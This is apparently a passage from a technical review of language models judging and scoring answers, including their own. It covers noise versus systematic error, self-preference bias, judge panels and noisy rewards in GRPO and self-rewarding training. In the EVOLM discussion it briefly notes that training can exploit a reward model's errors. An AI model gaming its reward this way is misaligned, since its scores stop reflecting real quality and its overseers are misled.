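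When several judge models are available, the best choice for each response is the one with the smallest product of price and noise variance. A judge that costs c per call can be called b/c times on a budget of b, so if each score has noise variance v, the mean score has variance cv/b. A judge that costs 1 per call and has a variance of 0.6 is therefore better value than one that costs 4 and has a variance of 0.2. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, prove that calling a single judge repeatedly is enough for each response, and that mixing in a worse-value judge cannot help.

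Their proof assumes that all the judges give a response the same expected score. If the cheap judge's expected score is off by d, its mean squared error is d² + cv/b, and a larger budget reduces only the second term. On HelpSteer2, the error of Lee and colleagues' method levelled off above zero as the budget grew, and they suggest that such differences between the judges may be the reason.

### More calls or more responses

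A budget can also go towards generating more responses instead of judging each one more often. Suppose the goal is to estimate the average score of a model's responses, for example to compare two versions of the model. Let b be the variance of the expected scores between responses and v the noise variance of one call. With N responses and k calls on each,

variance of the average = (b + v/k) / N.

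If a response costs c_r and a judge call costs c_j, then N responses cost N(c_r + k·c_j). For a total budget of C, N is C/(c_r + k·c_j), and the variance becomes

(b + v/k)(c_r + k·c_j) / C = (b·c_r + v·c_j + k·b·c_j + v·c_r/k) / C.

Only the last two terms inside the brackets depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, so k² = v·c_r/(b·c_j) and

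k* = √( (c_r/c_j) · (v/b) ).

Repeated calls are thus worthwhile when responses are expensive compared with judge calls, or when the judge's noise is large compared with the real spread of the scores. If a response costs as much as ten calls, with v = 0.64 and b = 0.25, then k* is √25.6, or about 5. The table shows what a budget worth 1,000 judge calls buys in this case.

| Calls per response | Responses | Standard error of the average |
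|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 77 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 67 | 0.075 |
| 8 | 56 | 0.077 |
| 11 | 48 | 0.080 |

Using three to eleven calls is nearly as good as using five, so rough estimates of the variances are enough. A single call is clearly worse. But if a response costs no more than a judge call, which is plausible when a model scores its own short answers, k* falls to 1.6 and there is little reason to use more than two calls.

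The same rule applies to repeated runs of a model on a coding benchmark, where the main expense is writing new problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) puts the ratio of within-problem to between-problem variance at 0.28, so the best number of runs per problem is 0.53 times the square root of the ratio of the cost of a problem to the cost of a run. Five runs are best if a problem costs as much as 88 runs. If problems cost ten times that much, 16 runs would be best, but staying at five widens the confidence interval by only 1.3%. If they cost a tenth as much, using five runs widens it by 9%. The paper also notes that separating the two variances requires at least two runs per problem.

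When items differ greatly, new items should be added before any are repeated. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. The best plan was to use new questions first and add different wordings of the prompt only when the questions ran out.

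When several judge models are available, having only one of them score each response can give a more precise average. Suppose the budget covers six calls to three judges, which score 0.3 points above their common average, exactly at it, and 0.3 points below it. All three can score the same two responses, or they can take turns scoring six. The consistent differences between judges cancel out either way, but taking turns averages over three times as many responses. *CyclicJudge* (2026) proves that, ignoring the cost of the responses, taking turns is never less precise than having every judge score every response or picking a judge at random for each one. The advantage is largest when the budget is small.

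All of this applies only to estimating an average. Taking turns would be a poor way to rank the six responses, because those scored by the lenient judge would have an unfair advantage. The formula for k* does not apply to ranking either, because scoring more responses makes the average more precise without making any single response's score more reliable.

For preference pairs, a more suitable target is the gap between the expected scores of the answers that come out highest and lowest. If expected scores and noise both follow normal distributions, the average gap is

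2 · e_N · √b · √R_k,

where R_k is the reliability of the mean of k calls and e_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight). More answers increase e_N, and more calls increase R_k. With b = 0.25 between answers to one prompt and v = 0.64, the results are:

| Answers and calls per answer | Average gap | Cost if an answer costs 1 call | Cost if an answer costs 10 calls |
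|---|---|---|---|
| 8 answers, 1 call | 0.75 | 16 | 88 |
| 4 answers, 3 calls | 0.76 | 16 | 52 |
| 2 answers, 7 calls | 0.48 | 16 | 34 |

The middle row shows the setup in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop. When generating an answer takes as much compute as a judge call, eight answers with one call each would work equally well. When answers are long and take much more compute, four answers with three calls each give the same gap with about 40% less compute.

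## Errors that averaging leaves in place

Let d be the systematic error in a judge's scores for one response, and v the variance of the judge noise. The mean of k independent calls misses the real quality by d plus the noise that remains. The remaining noise averages zero, so when the error is squared the product of the two terms averages zero as well:

mean squared error = d² + v/k.

As k grows, the mean converges on the judge's expected score, and the mean squared error falls to d² and no further.

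Take a model whose expected score for its own answer is 3.8 when the answer deserves 3.2, so that d = 0.6. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the noise is roughly normal, averaging has these effects:

| Calls | Mean squared error | Its square root | Chance that the mean is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 90% |
| 11 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 99% |
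| 100 | 0.37 | 0.61 | almost 100% |

Averaging brings the score closer to the true value. But a single call underrates the answer about a quarter of the time, while the average of eleven calls overrates it in nearly every run, by a similar amount each time. Someone who judged the score only by the agreement between runs would therefore trust it more, even though it overrates the answer more often.

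The random and systematic parts of the error are equal when the number of calls, k, is v/d². Here that is 1.8, so systematic error is the larger part from the second call on. If d were 0.1, the two parts would be equal at 64 calls. The value of extra calls therefore depends on d, which can't be estimated from the calls themselves.

### How strongly models favor their own answers

Self-preference is the systematic error most specific to self-scoring. It is hard to measure, because a strong model that rates its own answers above those of other models may simply be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, deal with this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to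 every question, in shuffled order and without the authors' names. The measure for each answer is

answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its author places it third, the bias is +2.

The eight models favored their own answers by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Every model did so, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each judge ranked each set of answers only once, but judge noise cannot explain the result because it averages out over thousands of rankings. More calls per question would narrow the confidence interval but would not move the average towards zero.

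A simple win rate would have been a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also liked them best, and its bias was a moderate +0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answers above only 18.8% of the others but was still slightly biased towards its own. A low self-score does not rule out self-preference either. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, on a five-point scale, than the other judges gave them, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher, probably because it was strict with every answer and less strict with its own.

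Dropping the grading criteria hardly changed the bias (+1.26 on a subset of 100 questions). The bias was smaller in 200 simulated patient consultations, between +0.53 and +0.62. The study's main weakness is that it uses the other judges as the standard. If a model is correct on a clinical point that the other seven miss, the study counts its higher ranking of its own answer as bias. Ansari and colleagues had not completed the review by doctors that could settle such cases.

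Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that many models lean the other way. Two outside models scored 20 models' answers to 100 general requests on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with equally good ones at temperature 0, in both orders. A choice counted as firm only if the model picked the same answer both times. The researchers took the rate at which each model firmly chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it firmly chose a designated answer when other models had written both.

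LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 firmly chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored other models and three were close to zero. One of those three, Llama-3.2-3B, scored near zero because it made almost no firm choices, with a rate of 0.7% in both conditions.

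Yang and colleagues argue that the subtraction also removes general preferences, such as one for long answers, but this holds only if the judge's own answers are of ordinary length. In the baseline, every win for a long answer is a loss for a shorter one, so the baseline averages half the share of firm choices, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them would therefore still appear to favor itself. The quality matching is also rough, since the two outside models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the tolerance.

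The two studies used different models, tasks and standards, any of which could explain why they disagree about the usual direction of the bias. Both found large differences between models, so a correction measured on one judge should not be applied to another.

### Self-preference or plain error

A model that has answered a question wrongly may also fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that many experiments mistake this failure for self-preference. In the usual test, a judge compares its own worse answer with another model's better one, and researchers record the probability that it votes for its own. As a control, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's answer with a third model's worse answer to the same question and recorded the probability that the judge voted for that answer.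 They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

The table gives some of their results. The AlpacaEval questions are general requests, and the figures in the middle column follow by subtraction.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
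| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The judges were older models, so the share may be different for current models, but the same confusion can arise with any judge.

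The control also changes which models look biased. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how often a judge chose its own answers with how often the combined verdict of three strong outside models favored them. By this measure, the smallest models looked most biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points too often, and the 14-billion-parameter version only 2.1 points too often. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to Chen and colleagues' published answers, the order reversed. The excess was −0.2 points for the 0.5-billion version, 4.9 for the 7-billion, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. The smallest model voted almost at random, so it often chose its own bad answers without favoring them.

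In a similar case from *CyclicJudge*, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers 8.02 out of 10, which tied them for first place among five models, while all four other judges put them last. Qwen mostly failed to tell the models apart, giving each an average between 7.87 and 8.02, so its high ranking of its own answers is not clear evidence of self-preference.

Averaging removes neither kind of error, but self-preference can change the outcome of a vote. Going by the average probabilities in the table, a single call to Llama 3.3 70B rejects another model's wrong answer 58% of the time, and self-preference lowers this to 35% for the judge's own wrong answers. Voting helps only if a single vote is right more than half the time. If these averages held on every question, a majority of eleven independent calls would reject another model's wrong answer about 71% of the time and the judge's own only about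 14% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because the probabilities come from just 58 of the judge's wrong answers and surely vary between questions.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times over. All ten then scored each of the 300 selections three times on seven-point scales, without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 points lower. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003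 points. With those two judges included it was 0.18 points, although a statistical model that let the bias differ between judges showed no significant average effect.

Labels had a much clearer effect. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt described them as the judge's own than when it attributed them to another language model. The effect was about the same when the label was false. Each figure already averages three calls per selection, so more calls would only make the estimate of this shift more precise. In a follow-up with written research proposals, scored out of 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

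In the clinical study, by contrast, naming the author of every answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A version name may identify the model as the author less clearly than the phrase "your own selection" does. Leaving authorship out of the prompt is an easy precaution, but most of the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured arose without any names.

Style may account for much of that remainder. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in one common style, Llama-3.1-8B's excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. A preference for style would also explain why blind self-preference nearly disappeared in a task where the judges saw only prewritten sentences. A judge could then favor its own work without recognizing it, by giving higher scores to its own style.

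### When a bias cancels in a ranking

Most of these studies compare answers from different models. In a self-rewarding loop, one model writes all the candidates, so any bonus it gives equally to everything it writes cancels when the candidates are compared. Self-preference in this narrow sense is therefore a small problem for such a loop, though a serious one for a benchmark that ranks rival models. Bias from an "own" label also cancels if every candidate carries the label.

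The bonus no longer cancels when it would push scores past the top of the scale. If two answers deserve 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5, adding 0.6 would put both above the maximum, and the judge may give both a 5. The bonus also doesn't cancel when a system compares scores with a fixed threshold. A rule that keeps every answer scoring at least 4 would also admit answers that deserve 3.4.

More often, the trouble is an error that differs between the candidates. In this example, the model favors both of its answers by 0.6 points and also gives the longer one an undeserved 0.5:

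| | Short answer | Long answer | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 3.5 | 3.2 | +0.3 |
| Self-preference | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Length bonus | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expected score | 4.1 | 4.3 | −0.2 |

With a noise standard deviation of 0.8, the better, shorter answer ranks first 43% of the time with a single call per answer, 28% with the average of eleven calls, and 4% with the average of a hundred.

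A length effect of this kind is realistic. In the clinical study, doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.31 places, slightly more than the average self-preference, after adjustment for the question, the judge, the author and the position of the answer. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since longer answers can contain more useful detail. When an answer was twice as long, self-preference fell by 0.54 places on the clinical questions but rose by 0.24 to 0.33 in the simulated consultations. Because self-preference varies with length, it does not cancel out completely in a ranking.

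Style can have the same effect within one model's answers. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges prefer text that is more predictable to them. If so, the most typical of four candidates has an advantage over an unusual one.

An error that the model cannot detect is harder to correct. For example, a model that has learned a false date might write it in three of four candidate answers and give the correct date in the fourth. When the model scores the four, it rates the correct answer lower in most calls, and averaging makes that answer more certain to rank last. If all four contain the false date, the error affects their scores equally, and the ranking can still favor clearer writing. But training cannot reinforce the correct date, because no preference pair contains it.

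Changing what the judge compares can reduce some of these errors, because it changes the expected scores. Yang and colleagues asked four strongly biased judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority of the five choices. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Asking for an explanation before the verdict reduced the bias less reliably and sometimes raised it slightly. The researchers did not test whether the five-part prompt helps a model rank its own answers.

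### Stable judges that disagree with people

In Tiwari's study, LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores for GPT-2's answers almost perfectly but was a poor judge of them. Nine people rated the same answers and agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. The table also includes the study's second judge, Qwen2.5-7B.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three calls | 97.3% | 92.3% |
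| Correlation with human ratings | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average overrating (points out of 100) | 23.0 | 9.5 |
| Average size of the error (points) | 27.7 | 18.6 |

LLaMA's scores were more repeatable but less accurate, and almost none of their 27.7-point error was noise. Subtracting the average overrating of 23 points would bring them closer to the human scores overall, but the correlation between the two would remain 0.275, so a self-training loop would still get nearly the same poor ranking.

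The average also hides large differences between subjects. LLaMA's correlation with the human ratings was 0.592 for factual questions but 0.026 for mathematics, while Qwen's was 0.506 for mathematics but 0.130 for reasoning. These figures are rough because each subject had only 60 answers. Even so, anyone who checks a judge against human ratings should do so separately for each kind of task it will score.

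### Panels of different judges

If one judge's systematic error survives repetition, an obvious remedy is to average over different judges. Their errors on a response have a part c that they all share and individual parts that differ between them. If the individual parts are independent with variance u, and each of J judges scores the response k times, then

mean squared error = c² + u/J + v/(J·k).

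More calls to each judge reduce only the last term. More judges also reduce the middle one, but nothing in the formula reduces c².

Differences between judges can be much larger than the noise in one judge's repeated scores. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score the same outputs ten times at temperature 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the quality being rated. When GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 scored the same outputs, the standard deviation between the three was between 0.100 and 0.221. This is two to four times as large, and the variance is about 5 to 17 times as large. The ratio would probably be smaller at a higher temperature, where each judge is noisier.

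If one judge's repeated scores for a response have a standard deviation of 0.05, and different judges' average scores for it have a standard deviation of 0.2, then the average of nine calls to one judge differs from the average of a large pool of such judges with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Making three calls to each of three judges reduces this to about 0.12 with the same number of calls.

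The judges differed partly because they applied different standards. When judging whether answers were faithful to their sources, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score to 90% of the outputs. It accepted a causal link only if the source stated it outright, whereas Llama also accepted a reasonable inference. A panel's mean lies somewhere between these two standards. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that public authorities may prefer the strict one, in which case GPT-4o mini alone would serve them better than the panel. They found no significant self-preference in any of the three judges, but with only 40 of each judge's own outputs per measure, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

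A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. If three judges have errors of +0.6, +0.5 and −0.2 on a response, their mean score is 0.3 points too high, while the third judge's score is 0.2 points too low.

The scores from Tiwari's two judges correlated at 0.531 with each other, more than either correlated with the human ratings. Putting both judges on a common scale and averaging them would give a correlation with the human ratings of about 0.35, hardly better than Qwen's 0.34 alone. If the two judges' scores had been uncorrelated, the same average would have reached 0.43. Agreement between different models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may have learned the same mistakes or the same tastes.

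Letting judges take turns makes it possible to estimate a panel's average with few judge calls. *CyclicJudge* tested this on MT-Bench with five models as both writers and judges, using five judge calls per question. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's.

| How the calls were assigned | Different winner |
|---|---|
| One judge for all questions | 51% |
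| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on the same answer | 27% |
| Judges in rotation | 20% |

The standard here is the panel's average rather than human opinion, and the paper acknowledges that this average includes any bias all five judges share. The results therefore do not test for that shared error.

Since rotation is unsuitable for ranking individual answers, a loop with a panel would have to show every candidate to every judge. With four candidates and three judges, that takes twelve calls, the same number as scoring each candidate three times, as Yuan and colleagues' loop does. Two of the three judges would be outside models, so the loop would no longer be purely self-rewarding. Choosing them from other companies seems sensible. In the clinical study, judges ranked the answers of their own company's two models 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies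 did. This figure includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it does not isolate a preference for the company's other model.

It is uncertain whether a panel would also train a better model, because higher accuracy on a test of judges does not guarantee a better reward. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards for training the same 8-billion-parameter model. A separate scoring model with 86.4% accuracy on RewardBench 2 produced the weakest result, an average of 59.7% on twelve benchmarks. Such a model outputs a number directly instead of sampling text, so sampling noise cannot explain the weak result. Li and colleagues consider it consistent with earlier findings that training can exploit a reward's errors.

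The best result, 69.3%, came from a single small judge with 1.7 billion parameters. The model in training wrote the grading criteria for each question and learned to write ones that helped this judge tell better answers from worse. With the same judge, criteria from GPT-4.1 led to 66.7%, and criteria from the 8-billion-parameter model without that training led to 67.5%. The trained criteria often included expected intermediate results, which the small judge only had to look for in the answer.

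## What noisy self-scores do to a training reward

Training uses thousands of scores, and judge noise makes some of them too high and others too low. When each update is proportional to the scores, the errors cancel over many updates, so averaging several calls per response is arguably unnecessary. Common training methods add steps that weaken or break this cancellation. The algebra is the same for self-scores and for scores of other models' answers, but the experiments that test it used separate judges or votes over final answers, not self-scores.

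### Noise that cancels without averaging

Suppose training makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its score minus the group's average. Let qᵢ be the expected score of response i, nᵢ the judge noise in its score, and gᵢ the change to the model's parameters that makes the response more likely. One prompt then contributes

Σ (qᵢ − q̄)·gᵢ + Σ (nᵢ − n̄)·gᵢ

to the update. The second sum averages zero, because the noise averages zero for every response. If the prompts call for similar changes, the first part grows in proportion to the number of prompts, while the second grows only with its square root. In a batch of 256 prompts, the noise is therefore 16 times smaller relative to the signal than with a single prompt. Extra judge calls would reduce it further, but so would extra prompts, which also give the model something new to learn from.

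Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, prove a version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, where ε is below 1/2. A response that deserves a 1 then gets 1 − ε on average, and one that deserves a 0 gets ε. The difference between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε, but the expected update keeps the same direction. An error rate of 30% shrinks the update to 40% of its proper size, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

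To test this, they took 636 groups of answers to mathematics problems from a small Qwen model and corrupted the correct labels either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. The table shows the estimated cosine between the expected update from the corrupted labels and the one from the correct labels. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means training would push the model away from correct answers. Values slightly above 1 are due to estimation error.

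| Labels reversed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors do little damage because all prompts share the model's parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. The rest of the batch outweighs a wrong label unless errors on other prompts shift the output in the same direction.

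Pooling across prompts can therefore reduce systematic errors specific to one response, which repeated calls leave in place. It does not remove a preference that recurs on every prompt, such as one for long answers.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured an error that may be of the first kind. They rewrote each of 60 travel plans in 55 ways without changing the content. At temperature 0, Gemini 3 Flash gave the same score when it judged an unchanged plan again, but its scores for different versions of one plan had a variance of up to 1.72 (a standard deviation of 1.3 points). In one case, changing only the order in which the plan discussed the travellers moved the score from 3.5 to 5.5. This error could still cancel over many prompts if the judge does not favor the same kind of presentation everywhere.

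Even when errors cancel within an update, the final model can still end up worse. Wilson and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice, once with correct labels and once treating the majority answer as correct. The two sets of labels gave nearly the same update direction at the start and again at step 20. But by step 20, the accuracy of the model's majority answer on the MATH-500 benchmark had risen from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct labels and to only 77.2% with majority labels. In a shorter test, doubling the batch did not close the gap. Majority-vote errors are not judge noise, so noisy scores may not do the same harm, but the result is a reason not to judge a reward by single updates.

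### Picking the highest and lowest scores

A self-rewarding loop like Yuan and colleagues' keeps the answers with the highest and lowest scores, which are also the ones most likely to have large errors. Suppose four answers are equally good and single scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution exceeds the lowest by 2.06 standard deviations on average, so the expected gap is about 1.65 points with one call per answer. Averaging three calls per answer reduces it to 0.95 points. On a five-point scale, either gap looks like a clear preference, even though it comes entirely from noise.

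If the answers do differ in expected score, the fraction of the observed gap that is real averages R_k, the reliability of the mean score. The table assumes four answers whose expected scores have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Calls per answer | Observed gap | Real gap | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.55 | 28% |
| 3 | 1.40 | 0.76 | 54% |
| 8 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 76% |

When training pairs are selected by averaged scores instead of single ones, the two responses in a pair differ more in real quality, even though the observed gap between their scores is smaller. So a wide gap between single scores is poor evidence that a pair is worth training on, and keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps also selects for the largest scoring errors.

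Random labels on equally good answers do not push the model in any consistent direction, because each answer is as likely to be preferred as rejected. But preference training often goes through a fixed set of pairs more than once without judging them again, so the model can keep fitting the same random labels.

Keeping only the best-scoring answer can also distort training. Suppose three answers always get a 4, while a fourth gets a 5 in 40% of calls and a 3 in the rest. The fourth has the lowest expected score, 3.8, yet with one call per answer it gets the top score 40% of the time. Averaging three calls per answer lowers this to 35%, and averaging eleven lowers it to 25%, the same as choosing at random. An answer's scores might vary like this because it contains a mistake that the judge detects only in some calls. Keeping the top scorer would then reward mistakes that are hard to detect.

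### Dividing by the spread

GRPO uses all the scores but divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that this division magnifies noise when the real differences between responses are small. If there are no real differences, the advantages consist only of noise, and averaging doesn't make them smaller. A hundred calls per response would reduce the noise from 0.8 to 0.08 points, but the division would scale the advantages back up to a standard deviation of 1.

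The largest advantages occur in nearly unanimous groups, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) shows with a group of eight responses that splits seven to one. If seven responses get a 1 and one gets a 0, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split. The response that got a 0 has an advantage of −2.65, whereas every advantage in an even split is either 1 or −1.

Averaging can make this worse. Suppose eight responses are equally good and the judge approves each of them in 98% of calls. With one call per response, all eight get the same verdict 85% of the time, and the group produces no update. With eight calls per response, their scores are all the same only about 27% of the time. In about half of the other cases, the judge rejects a response in exactly one of the 64 calls. That response then has a reward of 7/8 while the others have 1, and dividing by the group's standard deviation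 gives it an advantage of −2.65, the same as if the judge had rejected it in all eight calls.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves the general result for recommendation systems, where the votes come from different responders rather than repeated judge calls. With rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of eight, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the scale by a factor of at most 1.51 between groups. With rewards averaged over n votes, it can magnify a single vote n times. Training a Llama model with such averages broke down after about 850 steps. A Qwen model trained normally once the researchers also controlled the length of its lists, so the breakdown is a worst case rather than the usual outcome.

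The obvious remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the important difference between these methods. In the experiments of *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, leaving out the division improved results when rewards were fine-grained and noisy, but made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact.

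Averaging also has more effect without the division. With one call per response, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.80 in a group without real differences and 0.94 in a group with a real spread of 0.5. With eight calls, the standard deviations fall to 0.28 and 0.57, so the group without real differences has about half as much influence as the other, instead of an equal amount.

### A noise test before training

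Whether a reward needs averaging depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences between responses to the same prompt. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a Thomson Reuters report on a model for legal, tax and news work, describes a way to measure this before training. The judges in that work were separate models.

They take a fixed sample of prompts with N responses each and score every response in J independent calls with identical settings. The variance of the J scores, averaged over all responses, estimates the judge noise, σ²_judge. They then draw one of the J scores at random for each response, subtract the group's mean, and calculate the expected variance of the resulting advantages, σ²_adv. Real differences and judge noise both contribute to this variance, so subtracting the noise leaves the signal:

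SNR² = σ²_adv / σ²_judge − 1,

where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. If the expected scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise one of 0.8, the advantage variance is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89, and SNR² is 0.89/0.64 − 1 = 0.39. The SNR is 0.625, which is simply 0.5/0.8. A judge whose scores have nothing to do with the response has an SNR of zero on average, however many calls the test uses.

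The test draws single scores because Thomson's training scores each response only once. Using the mean of the J scores would make the reward look less noisy than it is in training.

The ratio also shows what averaging could achieve, because the reliability of a mean of k scores is k·SNR²/(1 + k·SNR²). In the example it is 0.28 for one call and 0.76 for eight. Zheng and colleagues translate the same ratio into the probability that an advantage has the right sign. For a response whose expected score is one standard deviation from the average of a group of G responses, and for normally distributed noise, it is

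Φ( √k · SNR / √(1 − 1/G) ),

if each score is the mean of k calls. With eight responses per group, the probability is 75% for one call, 88% for three and 97% for eight. One call thus pushes even a clearly better or worse response in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. Over many prompts the correct pushes would still win, as the cancellation argument predicts, but much of the training would go into undoing earlier mistakes.

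Chen and colleagues used the test to reject rewards in which noise dominated, not to find the one with the highest ratio. They changed the judge model, the grading prompt, the amount of reasoning or the number of criteria per call instead of averaging more calls. For several tasks, the judge scores four to six separate criteria from 1 to 7, because giving a single overall grade would require the judge to weigh the criteria against one another, and that weighting varies between calls.

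The Thomson team describes the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as an imperfect measure, but one that predicted whether a reward would rise during training. A rising reward does not prove that the model is improving, and the SNR cannot detect systematic error. For example, a judge that only counted words would have no noise and would separate responses perfectly. The team therefore still checked its rewards against experts' preferences and used the SNR as a cheap filter between expert reviews.

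### Scores that cannot separate the candidates

A reward can also fail because the judge gives most candidates the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, at temperature 0. One Llama model wrote three of the four responses and another wrote the fourth, so the candidates were nearly as alike as those in a self-rewarding loop, although GPT-5 was not judging its own responses.

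The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings over the whole set, which many teams would consider acceptable, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the scores. The judge used only about 20 different values on its 101-point scale, and 66.5% of the comparisons between similar candidates were ties. Choosing the top-scoring response, with ties broken at random, found the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This selection achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice.

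Asking the judge to compare two responses worked much better than having it score each one separately. On 7,000 pairs, the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When separate scores had tied but the reference ratings differed, the comparison nearly always gave a verdict and was right 78.5% of the time. The judge could evidently tell many of these responses apart, but its separate scores did not show the difference. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad response, which raises the overall figure. The advantage was also less consistent when the judge had to choose among four responses. Landesberg did not average repeated scores or train a model on any of them.

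In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a coarse scoring scale with a finer one by training two small Qwen models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. The models gave eight responses per question, and a judge assessed each response against a list of criteria, using either true or false or a rating from 0 to 10. A stronger model graded the results of the training.

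Compared with true-or-false verdicts, ratings reduced ties in all eight training setups. They also led to the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge but only three of eight with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The largest difference with GPT-OSS-20B was on the ResearchQA benchmark, where the trained model scored 0.589 with ratings and 0.557 with true-or-false verdicts.

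The ratings were not more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, they agreed less often with the majority verdict of three stronger models, even though training on them usually produced better models. But they were more repeatable over five identical calls in seven of eight settings, so a finer scale can provide some of the benefits of averaging (fewer ties and steadier scores) with a single call.

The order of the judge's output also mattered. Asking for the verdict first and the critique afterwards gave the best average result in 12 of 16 comparisons, while critique first and no critique each did best in only about three. The verdict alone was the most repeatable format, even though it rarely gave the best result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it.

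### Training with more or fewer calls

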